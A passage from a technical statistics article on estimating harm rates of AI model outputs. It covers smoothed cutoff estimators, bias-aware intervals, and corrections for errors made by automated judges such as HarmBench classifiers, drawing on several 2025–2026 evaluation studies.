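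The paper also estimates what share of applicants in the job-training experiment should receive training, using earlier earnings and education as features. If training is free, the estimated share is 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.05. If training costs $774 per person, the share is 0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.07. Both intervals extend past 1 because the normal approximation does not restrict them to values between 0 and 1.

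These intervals are very wide for a sample of about 9,000 people. If the researchers had known each person's expected effect and only had to count, the standard error for a share of 0.80 would have been about 0.004. The reported standard error is 0.137, more than 30 times as large. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which side of zero each person's expected effect is on.

The width of the interval also depends on how the researchers estimate the density of the features near the boundary. The main method treats years of education as continuous. With the $774 cost, three alternatives that treat it as a category give the same estimate, 0.80, but their intervals are 0.61 to 0.98, 0.66 to 0.94 and 0.68 to 0.91. All three exclude 1, which implies that training some applicants would not be worth the cost. The main interval includes 1, so it does not rule out that training every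 applicant would be worth the cost. Testers who report a pass rate this way should repeat the calculation with several density estimates.

### The sigmoid score for a harm rate

The sigmoid gives a similar estimator for harm rates. The formulas from here to the comparison with the slope of the excess-harm curve are derivations from standard kernel calculations, not published theorems. Suppose every output in the sample has a human label and the testers use cross-fitting. Let σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), with slope σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The smoothed target is

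θ_s = E[σ(s(γ0(X) − c))],

and the orthogonal score for one output is

σ(s(γ̂ − c)) + s·σ′(s(γ̂ − c))·(Y − γ̂).

As before, partial labelling adds the weight R/e0(X) to the second term.

The sigmoid is the distribution function of a logistic random variable, so θ_s is the average rate above a random cutoff with mean c and standard deviation 1.81/s. The estimator is thus a kernel method of order J = 2 with bandwidth 1/s. The logistic kernel is positive everywhere, while Levy and van der Laan assume a kernel that is zero outside a finite range.

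At the cutoff, the weight on the residual is s/4. With a steepness of 50, an output with an estimated harm probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 12.5, so its score is 6.75 if the rater labels it harmful and −5.75 if not. In the running example, about 120 of the 2,000 outputs have harm probabilities within 0.04 of the cutoff, and their labels largely determine the correction.

The correction still helps. Suppose a regularised fit pulls every harm probability a tenth of the way toward the overall mean of 25%. An output's estimate then reaches 0.5 only if its true harm probability is at least 0.528, and the plug-in rate is 10.5% instead of the true 12.5%. At a steepness of 50, the corrected score averages 12.8%. Most of the remaining gap is smoothing bias, because the smoothed target is 12.7%.

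### How the variance grows with steepness

The residual Y − γ0 has variance γ0(1 − γ0), so the correction adds

E[s²·σ′(s(γ0 − c))²·γ0(1 − γ0)]

to the variance of the score. Let f be the density of γ0(X). Only outputs near the cutoff matter when s is large, so we can replace γ0(1 − γ0) by c(1 − c) and the density by f(c). Substituting u = s(t − c) turns the average into

s·f(c)·c(1 − c)·∫ σ′(u)² du = s·f(c)·c(1 − c)/6.

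The added variance is proportional to s. For excess harm, the weight on the residual never exceeds 1.10, so a steeper sigmoid does not add variance in this way.

The formula also shows why some rates are harder to estimate than others. A cutoff in a sparse region, where f(c) is small, reduces precision only slightly. If a judge's features separated harmful from harmless outputs almost perfectly, few outputs would score near 0.5, and the testers could use a steep sigmoid without losing much precision.

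### How the bias depends on the density

Averaging the rate over blurred cutoffs has no first-order effect, because the blur is symmetric. The second-order effect depends on how the rate curves as the cutoff moves. If f is smooth near the cutoff, the smoothing bias is approximately

−f′(c)·π²/(6s²).

The density usually decreases near a high cutoff, so f′(c) is negative and the smoothed rate is too high. More outputs lie just below the cutoff, where the sigmoid gives them some weight instead of none, than just above it, where it gives them less than full weight. The sigmoid always biases the estimate of excess harm downward, so the same smoothing can overstate a harm rate and understate excess harm in the same data.

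A weaker assumption gives a weaker bound. If f is at most M but may change abruptly, outputs below the cutoff add at most

M·∫ σ(−u) du/s = M·ln 2/s,

with the integral taken over positive u. Outputs above the cutoff remove at most the same amount. Since the two effects have opposite signs, the total bias is at most M·ln 2/s in absolute value, or about 0.69·M/s.

Without a limit on the density near the cutoff, the bias may not vanish as the steepness s grows. An output at distance |t| from the cutoff contributes an error of 1/(1 + exp(s·|t|)), which approaches ½ as |t| shrinks. So for any s, if a population lies close enough to the cutoff, nearly half of it is counted wrongly. For excess harm, the error is |t|/(1 + exp(s·|t|)), and the factor |t| keeps it to at most about 0.278/s. Park's bound, which needs no margin condition, relies on that factor, so it does not carry over to a rate.

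Suppose 10% of outputs have a harm probability of 0.51 and the steepness is 23. The sigmoid gives each of them a value of 0.56 instead of 1, which lowers the rate by 4.4 percentage points. For the same outputs, smoothing lowers excess harm by only 0.04 points.

### The running example

The running example has 2,000 labels, a true rate of 12.5%, and a density at the cutoff of 0.75, with a slope of −3. The smoothing bias is therefore about 4.93/s², and the correction adds s/32 to the variance of the score.

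| Steepness | Smoothing bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 0.2 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0.05 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

The last column combines bias and standard error but leaves out the first-stage remainder. A naive standard error, which counts outputs as if the estimated harm probabilities were exact, is 0.7 points. At a steepness of 50, an interval of 1.96 naive standard errors around the corrected estimate would contain the true rate about 39% of the time.

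Steepness has to rise slowly with the sample size. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives

s = {24·n·(f′(c)·π²/6)²/(f(c)·c(1 − c))}^(1/5).

In the running example, the mean squared error is smallest at a steepness of about 23, where the bias is 0.9 points, the standard error 2.0 points and the root-mean-square error 2.2 points. The mean squared error changes little near its minimum, so a steepness of 20 does almost as well.

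Because s grows like n^(1/5), the error shrinks like n^(−2/5), the rate that the plug-in theory gives for p = 2. The testers would need about 80,000 labels to reduce the root-mean-square error from 2.2 to 0.5 points. If they knew the harm probabilities and only had to count, they would need about 4,400 outputs.

### A bias-aware interval for the rate

At the best steepness the bias is nearly half a standard error, so an ordinary interval would contain the true rate less often than it should. The testers can widen it with the Armstrong–Kolesár critical values already used for excess harm. To do so, they have to assume a limit on the bias, by bounding either the slope of the density near the cutoff or its height. The table gives the interval for an estimate equal to the true rate of 12.5%, with the steepness chosen to minimise the mean squared error at the assumed limit.

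| Assumption near the cutoff | Steepness | Largest bias | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of f between −3 and 3 | 23 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points | 8.2–16.8% |
| Slope of f between −6 and 6 | 30 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points | 7.6–17.4% |
| f at most 1 | 40 | 1.7 points | 2.6 points | 6.5–18.5% |

Doubling the permitted slope widens the interval only slightly, because the testers can use a steeper sigmoid. Relying on a density limit alone widens it more, because the bias bound then shrinks like 1/s instead of 1/s², the best steepness grows like n^(1/3), and the error shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

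The testers cannot tell from the data which row to use, because they see estimated harm probabilities, whose density can differ from f. Regularisation squeezes the estimates together, and noise in the fit spreads them out. The limit on the slope or height is therefore an assumption about the population, and the testers should choose it before looking at the estimated rate.

### The cost of first-stage error

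The intervals in the table also assume that the first-stage remainder is negligible. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder for one output is half the squared error in γ̂ times the second derivative of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.096·s². If r is the root-mean-square error of γ̂,

|remainder| ≤ 0.048·s²·r².

The bound on the remainder for excess harm, (s/4)·r², grows with s, while the bound for the rate grows with s². At a steepness of s = 23 and r = 0.05, the remainder could reach 6.4 points for the rate and 1.4 points for excess harm.

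A limit on the largest error gives a better bound, because the second derivative is large only in a window of width about 1/s around the cutoff. If no estimate near the cutoff is off by more than ε, and ε is small compared with 1/s, the remainder is at most about ¼·f(c)·s·ε². This matches the (largest error)²/δ of Levy and van der Laan. With ε = 0.02 and a steepness of 23, the bound is about 0.2 points.

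Testers who trust only a root-mean-square bound have to include the remainder in the allowance. Suppose again that the slope of f is between −3 and 3. With r = 0.01, the remainder adds at most 0.3 points, and the interval at a steepness of 23 becomes 8.0–17.0%. With r = 0.05, the two bias bounds balance at a much lower steepness, 14. The total allowance is then 4.9 points, and the interval is 5.0–20.0%.

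The second interval is wide but excludes zero, unlike the corresponding interval for excess harm. This is because the 12.5% rate is large compared with its allowance, whereas excess harm in the same population is only 1.56 points. The rate interval requires an assumption about the slope of the density that the margin-free interval for excess harm does not.

With the archive of 200,000 labels from the earlier example, r is 0.005, and the remainder at a steepness of 23 is at most 0.06 points. But the noise from the 2,000 fresh labels remains, so the standard error is still 2.0 points.

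### The slope of the excess-harm curve

Raising the cutoff c by a small amount lowers the excess of every output above it by the same amount. The slope of excess harm with respect to c is therefore minus the rate of outputs above the cutoff. In the running example, excess harm is (1 − c)⁴/4 and its slope is −(1 − c)³, so the rate is (1 − c)³. Testers can estimate excess harm at many cutoffs with an orthogonal score, then get the rate by reversing the sign of the resulting curve's slope.

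Munch and Gerds (2026) apply this idea in *Nonparametric inference for sublevel-set probabilities of conditional average treatment effect functions* to the share of people whose expected treatment effect is at most a threshold. They prove that this share has no usable derivative, even if the effect function is infinitely differentiable. A smoother effect function therefore speeds up estimation but does not restore the standard correction. The area under the curve of the share plotted against the threshold has an influence function if the curve is continuous at the threshold.

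Since the share can only rise with the threshold, its area curve must be convex. An estimated area curve has small bumps that break this convexity. Munch and Gerds replace the estimated curve with its greatest convex minorant, the highest convex curve that never lies above it, and use the slope to estimate the share. This Grenander-type estimator needs no bandwidth, and its error shrinks like n^(−1/3). Its limiting distribution is Chernoff's distribution, the same kind of non-normal distribution that appears for cutoffs tuned to agree with raters.

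Their 95% interval extends on each side by

0.998·(2·v·f/√n)^(2/3),

where f is the density of the effects at the threshold and v is the standard deviation of the weighted residuals there. The translation to a harm rate is again a derivation. With a label on every output, v is √(c(1 − c)), which is 0.5 at a cutoff of 0.5. For the running example with 2,000 labels, the margin is 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 points for the sigmoid interval that assumes a slope between −3 and 3. The wider interval does not require a limit on the slope, although the testers still have to estimate the density at the cutoff.

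Munch and Gerds's conditions on the first stage are hard to check. They could not derive simple ones, but they report that a root-mean-square error shrinking faster than n^(−1/3) would be enough. Under that strong assumption, the plain plug-in estimator would converge faster than theirs but would have no known limiting distribution on which to base an interval.

They compared the estimators on data simulated from a diabetes trial, with 1,500 to 10,000 people. The Grenander-type estimator had less bias than the plug-in estimator in every experiment but a larger mean squared error in most settings. A tester who wants only a single estimate may therefore prefer the plug-in rate, and the correction is mainly useful for building an interval.

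Munch and Gerds also propose changing the target to the best piecewise-linear approximation of the share curve, with the joints fixed in advance. That target has an influence function, so its estimate converges at the root-n rate and has ordinary intervals. Using a smoothed harm rate with a fixed steepness also changes the target. At a steepness of 20, an output with a harm probability of 0.6 counts as 0.88 and one with 0.4 counts as 0.12. Testers can report this rate with an ordinary interval if the first stage is accurate enough and they state the steepness as part of the definition.

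### Ties change the target

An output exactly at the cutoff has a sigmoid value of ½ at every steepness. All other outputs approach 0 or 1 as s grows. The smoothed target therefore tends to

P(γ0(X) > c) + ½·P(γ0(X) = c).

In the earlier example with ties, 10% of outputs have a harm probability of exactly 0.5 and the rest follow the running example. The rate above the cutoff is 11.25%, and the rate at or above it is 21.25%. The smoothed rate tends to 16.25%, which is five points from each. More data or a steeper curve does not remove this gap. Ties do not create such a gap for the average gain that Park studies. Levy and van der Laan rule out ties by assuming a continuous distribution of effects.

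Ties also make the estimate noisier. Each tied output has a weight of s/4 on its residual, so the group adds

P(γ0(X) = c)·c(1 − c)·s²/16

to the variance of the score. This grows with s², whereas the outputs spread around the cutoff add an amount proportional to s. With 2,000 labels and a steepness of 50, the 10% of tied outputs raise the standard error from 2.9 to 5.2 points. If the testers increase s like n^(1/5), the standard error shrinks like n^(−0.3) instead of n^(−0.4).

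The limit is sometimes a sensible target. In pairwise comparisons, an output ties with the reference when raters prefer it exactly half the time, and counting a tie as half a pass treats the two models symmetrically. The testers then need to include this rule in the definition of the pass rate from the start, because a reader who expects the share strictly above 0.5 would get the wrong number.

If the rate has to be strict, the best remedy is to find the ties by other means. When two models return identical text, the testers can detect the tie by comparing the strings. They can remove those outputs, count them exactly, and apply the smoothed estimator to the rest. When ties can't be detected this way, labels cannot distinguish a harm probability of 0.500 from one of 0.501 at realistic sample sizes. The testers can then report the rates at cutoffs slightly below and slightly above c, each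 with its own interval. If the two rates are far apart, many outputs lie close to c, and a single rate at that cutoff would depend on differences too small to detect with the available data.

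## Rates defined by human judgement, with the judge as a proxy

Suppose a developer wants to know how often human raters would call a model's outputs harmful. The target is then the human harm rate, θ = E[Y], whose definition involves no cutoff. The judge serves only as a proxy that lets the testers estimate θ with fewer human labels. The missing derivative of the last sections is therefore no longer a problem, but the testers have to account for the judge's errors.

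### Three corrections and one formula

In the example from the first section, the true harm rate is 5%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and clears 95% of harmless ones. The testers have human labels for a random 500 outputs and only judge labels for another 10,000. Suppose the raters call 30 of the 500 harmful. The judge flags 27 of those 30, 23 of the other 470, and 925 of the 10,000.

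Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the first section's formula for the judge's rate, p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ), for θ. With estimates in place of p, the sensitivity q1 and the specificity q0, the result is

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1)/(q̂0 + q̂1 − 1).

Here q̂1 is 27/30 (90%), q̂0 is 447/470 (95.1%), and p̂ is 9.25%, so the corrected rate is 5.1%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to harm.

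Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error instead:

θ̂ = p̂ − (judge's rate on the labelled outputs − human rate on the labelled outputs).

The judge flagged 10.0% of the labelled outputs and the raters 6.0%, so the estimate is 9.25 − 4.0 = 5.25%.

The efficient estimator first asks how often raters call an output harmful when the judge returns the value S. Call this probability μ(S). With m human labels among N outputs in total, the estimate is

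θ̂ = (1/N)·Σ μ̂(S_i) + (1/m)·Σ (Y_j − μ̂(S_j)),

where the second sum runs over the labelled outputs only. Among these, 54% of the flagged ones and 0.67% of the others were harmful. Averaging those two shares over all 10,500 outputs gives 5.6%, and the second sum is zero because the residuals cancel within each group.

With yes-or-no flags, all of these estimates are versions of a single formula:

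θ̂ = human rate on the labelled outputs + λ·(judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs).

The judge flagged 10.0% of the labelled outputs but only 9.25% of the others, which suggests the labelled sample contained slightly more harm than usual. The methods differ in λ, which sets how far they adjust for that gap. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, a method called PPI++, matches the efficient estimator in large samples. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that λ = 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

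| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 6.0% | 0.97 points |
| Efficient estimator | 0.51 | 5.6% | 0.76 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 5.25% | 1.05 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.175 | 5.1% | 1.22 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is closest to the true 5% in this sample, but only by luck, since it has the largest standard error.

The efficient estimator cannot lose to human labels alone in large samples. With n outputs that have only judge labels, its variance is

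θ(1 − θ)/m · {1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)},

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's flag and the human label. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give this formula. In the example ρ² is 0.41, and the 500 human labels are worth about 820. An unlimited supply of judge labels would raise that only to about 850, because m labels are never worth more than m/(1 − ρ²).

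### Why the raw score needs no smoothing

Converting a score to a flag discards information. Suppose the flagged outputs in the example fall into two bands. Those with high scores make up 4.25% of all outputs, and 90% of them are harmful. Those with middling scores make up another 5%, and 13.5% of them are harmful. The remaining 90.75% of outputs have low scores and a harm probability of about 0.55%. If the testers estimate a separate harm probability for each band, the standard error falls from 0.76 to 0.57 percentage points, and the 500 labels give about the same precision as 1,470 labels would without the judge. If the score is continuous, they can fit a curve relating it to the probability of harm.

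This estimator is the orthogonal score from the first section, with the judge's score as the only feature. The estimated function μ̂ enters the average directly, not through an indicator, so the ordinary correction works. If the testers label a random sample and use cross-fitting, the bias is zero no matter how badly μ̂ fits.

The true μ need not be smooth in the score S either, because the orthogonality calculation differentiates with respect to the function μ, not S. For example, μ would jump at 0.5 if the judge used that score as a default when unsure.

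For the same reason, the testers can tune a cutoff on some folds and use the resulting flag as their proxy on the others. A poor cutoff widens the interval but doesn't change the target, whereas it would change the target if it defined a flag rate. The target includes an indicator only if they estimate a different quantity, such as the share of outputs with μ(S) above 0.5.

### Width and coverage in the 2026 comparisons

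Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data sets of 2,000 outputs, with human labels for 1% to 10% of the outputs and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. All the corrected 90% intervals covered the true value about 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to cover it too often. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave intervals typically 35–55% narrower than plain prediction-powered inference. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator. In a second simulation, the judge gave ratings from 1 to 3 and the true quality was continuous. Every corrected method still covered the true value about as often as it should, and a flexible estimate of the average quality at each rating gave the narrowest intervals.

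The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The data covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. A random tenth of the votes were treated as labelled. Across 1,000 splits, PPI++ and the efficient estimator had close to 90% coverage, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Intervals from plain prediction-powered inference were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range. The uncorrected judge had 0% coverage in several cases.

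However, the usual binomial formula gives an interval only 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The two judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46 on this task, which is too low to reduce the number of human labels needed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reach a similar conclusion for Rogan–Gladen. Their interval uses the variance

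{p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1}/J²,

where m1 and m0 are the numbers of human labels in the positive and negative class. They also add one or two artificial successes and failures to each count, which helps in small samples. In their simulations the nominal 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage at every true rate. On Chatbot Arena coverage was 95–99%, but none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten human labels alone.

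The condition Lee and colleagues derive for that comparison is harder to meet when harm is rare. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge labels are unlimited, both must exceed about 96% at a harm rate of 5%, but only about 85% at a rate of 50%.

Using a judge can still reduce the number of human labels needed on safety data. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests several debiased estimators on R-Judge, a set of conversations with safety labels, using 100 human labels at a time. The debiased intervals reached their stated coverage and were 16–20% narrower than intervals from the human labels alone, which would have needed 143 to 157 labels to match that width. Intervals from the judge alone were even narrower but rarely contained the true rate.

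When labels are very scarce, a method from Shen and colleagues estimates θ and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate together by maximum likelihood. It keeps the two judge parameters within limits computed from the human labels. On safety data, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, and by more than 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

The limits introduce bias, and if they are fixed and wrong, the bias remains however much data the testers collect. At a harm rate of 5%, an error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimated harm rate 19 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. The theory does not cover limits estimated from the same labels, so the lower mean squared error does not by itself justify a confidence interval.

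### How large judge error is in safety work

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges with human majority votes on 596 completions from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were general chat models given a short rubric. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The last two columns of the table are derived from Gao's figures, which imply that raters found about 270 completions (45%) harmful.

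| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harm rate it would report | Largest value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 294 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 141 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 110 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 102 |

The reported harm rate for the same completions could therefore range from 3% to 53%. A binomial interval around any of these figures would extend at most about four points on each side. Gao did not tune the rubric and used small open models, so other prompted judges may do much better.

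High precision is not enough if recall is low. The Qwen2.5-7B judge has the best precision of the four but misses more than 80% of the harm. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, but the product counts only the harm that the judge found. This gives 44% for the classifier, close to the 45% from human judgement, but only 29% for Phi-3.5-mini.

The classifier's precision also depends on how common harm is. If the classifier kept its sensitivity and specificity on a data set with 5% harm, it would flag 20% of outputs, and its precision would drop from 0.835 to 0.24. Multiplying 20% by the old precision would estimate the harm rate at about 17%, more than three times the true rate. Combining 100 human labels with the classifier would be as informative as having at most 125 human labels alone, down from 294.

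The error rates may not stay the same either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including the same HarmBench classifier, on outputs from jailbreak attempts on four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier agreed with raters on 45% of outputs in its worst setting, compared with 90% in Gao's data.

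Moving the cutoff did not help. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one, and is 0.5 for guessing. For the judge JailJudge on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. J at any cutoff is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, so if the curve stays close to the diagonal, J is near zero at every cutoff.

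The near-chance results apply to a difficult subset. Raters saw only outputs that another judge had already scored above 0.5, which excludes most plain refusals, and plain refusals are easy to classify. These judges would look better on a full set of outputs. But the outputs in the subset are the ones that would have counted as harmful in a report, and raters called only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches 78% to the harmful group, but its counts give 22%.)

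### Comparing rates from different judges or models

Harm rates from different judges are not comparable, because each depends on its judge's sensitivity and specificity. Using one judge for both models does not solve this if its error rates vary between models, as the example from Chouldechova and colleagues in the second section showed. They cite one study in which two judges often mistook a safe response style of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake on other models, and another which found that success rates changed with output length. They recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for every model under test.

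A pooled accuracy figure can hide differences in a scorer's error rates. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt. The automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 over all prompts, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% for one kind of prompt and 33.3% for another. Each kind had only 48 labelled responses, and a test did not reject the hypothesis that the rates were equal.

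A larger matched sample gave clearer evidence. For one pair of prompts, the difference was 9.3 points under the scorer and 2.3 under the reference labels, so the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so the true error could differ. For another pair, Crayton applied a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each prompt, and the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

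### Calibration labels from other data

Reusing human labels from an earlier evaluation requires some relationship between the judge and the raters to be the same in the old and new data. Which relationship must be stable depends on the correction. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen requires stable sensitivity and specificity, while prediction-powered inference requires a stable average error. The efficient estimator requires a stable harm probability at each score. These assumptions can conflict, as two variations on the three-band example show. The figures are for unlimited data, so all the errors are bias.

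| Change between old and new data | True rate | Efficient estimator | Prediction-powered inference | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls from 20% to 5%, with the judge's error rates unchanged | 5.0% | 8.6% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Middling scores rise from 5% to 20% of outputs, with harm at each score unchanged | 6.9% | 6.9% | 20.0% | 22.6% |

In the first row, the old data overstate how strongly a high score now indicates harm. Lee and colleagues consider this case the realistic one, because testers use the same judge and prompt throughout while accuracy varies from batch to batch. The second row could arise if a new model writes more borderline text. Most of the extra flags are then false alarms, so specificity falls and Rogan–Gladen counts many of them as harm.

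If the mix of outputs changes but raters would still judge each kind of output the same way, the testers can reweight the old labels by how common each kind of output is in the new data relative to the old. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that the old data must also contain every kind of output found in the new data. It notes that a failed reweighting does not prove that raters' verdicts have changed, since the estimated weights may be wrong.

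Fiedler studies a common shortcut for comparing two models, which is to measure the judge's error rates on one and apply them to both. Any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models is then multiplied by 1/J in the comparison. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 5%, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% on both, but its specificity is 95% on the first and 93% on the second. Rogan–Gladen with the first model's error rates gives an estimate of 7.2% for the second. If sensitivity were 30%, the same two-point mismatch would give 12.6%.

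In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from −49 to −19. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, each with an interval, and treating a difference near zero as necessary but not sufficient.

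*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a direct test of whether a calibration carries over to a new model. Testers collect some human labels for the new model and check whether the average residual, Y − μ̂(S), is zero. The paper stresses that a calibration can fail this test even when the prompts are identical, because the new model may write in a style that the judge scores differently.

With few labels, passing the test is only weak evidence that the bias is small. In the running example with yes-or-no flags, the average residual over 100 fresh labels has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the test would usually miss a bias of two points. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 1,100 labels. Testers with that many labels may as well use them to estimate the new model's rate directly.

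### Few flags and few harmful labels

If the judge flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes q̂0 − 1, which is never positive, so the estimated harm rate is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in a deployed agent that takes food orders. An automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, but human review of them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

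A few flags from the judge do not help much when its sensitivity is low and uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%, for sensitivities from 18% to 22% and specificities from 95% to 100%. They call this an illustration, because they measured sensitivity separately for each type of problem and did not measure specificity. When the judge flags nothing, the efficient estimator works better, because it reduces to the estimate from the human labels, which are then the only source of information.

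The human-labelled sample can also contain too few harmful examples. With a harm rate of 1% and 100 random labels, there is a 37% chance that none is harmful. Sensitivity, which Rogan–Gladen needs, then cannot be estimated. The efficient estimator returns 0% with a standard error of zero, and the normal interval for a flag rate fails in the same way. The rule of three still gives a valid upper limit of about 3%.

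The published simulations mostly don't cover this situation. Chen and colleagues tested no true rate below 10%. Lee and colleagues tested rates down to zero, but their main simulation fixed the number of positive labels at 100. At a harm rate of 5%, raters would have to read about 2,000 random outputs to find 100 harmful ones.

Testers can find more harm by sending suspicious outputs to raters more often, then weighting the labels as in the first section. In the three-band example, the best split of 500 labels is about 66 high-scoring, 88 middling and 346 low-scoring outputs. That yields about 73 harmful labels instead of 25 and lowers the standard error from 0.57 to 0.47 points. But only about two of the harmful labels come from the low-scoring band, and each moves the estimate by a quarter of a point, so the normal approximation remains shaky there.

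### A judge that measures the wrong thing

Every correction in this section moves the judge's rate toward the human labels. If a judge scores politeness when the testers care about harm, human labels for harm keep the estimate valid, but the interval is about as wide as it would be with those labels alone. Without such labels, testers can't detect the mistake from the scores, and adding more judges may not help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

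The agent that Zhang and colleagues studied also had this fault. Its judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, but half of the 30 recurring problems that people found, such as errors in the customer's cart, fit none of these categories. The judge's notes still described problems with order confirmation or the cart in 114 conversations, 113 of which it recorded under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores. Better statistics would not have caught these problems, but adding the missing categories to the rubric and having the gate use the scores might have.

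Human labels can follow the wrong definition too. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. That suits a study of refusals but would overstate the amount of usable dangerous information. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political content, and judged that only one would clearly lead to a policy violation if the model complied. Debiasing the success rate on those prompts would correct for the judge's errors, but the rate still would not measure policy violations.

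Smoothing does not affect this problem because it changes only how an estimate handles a cutoff. Suppose 25% of outputs are harmful and the judge's score is unrelated to harm. The probability of harm given the score is then 25% for every output, the same as with no features, so the rate above a cutoff of 0.5 is 0%, as in the second section. With more labels and a steeper sigmoid, the smoothed estimate converges to 0%, which is the correct value for a target that uses only that score, even though 25% of outputs are harmful.
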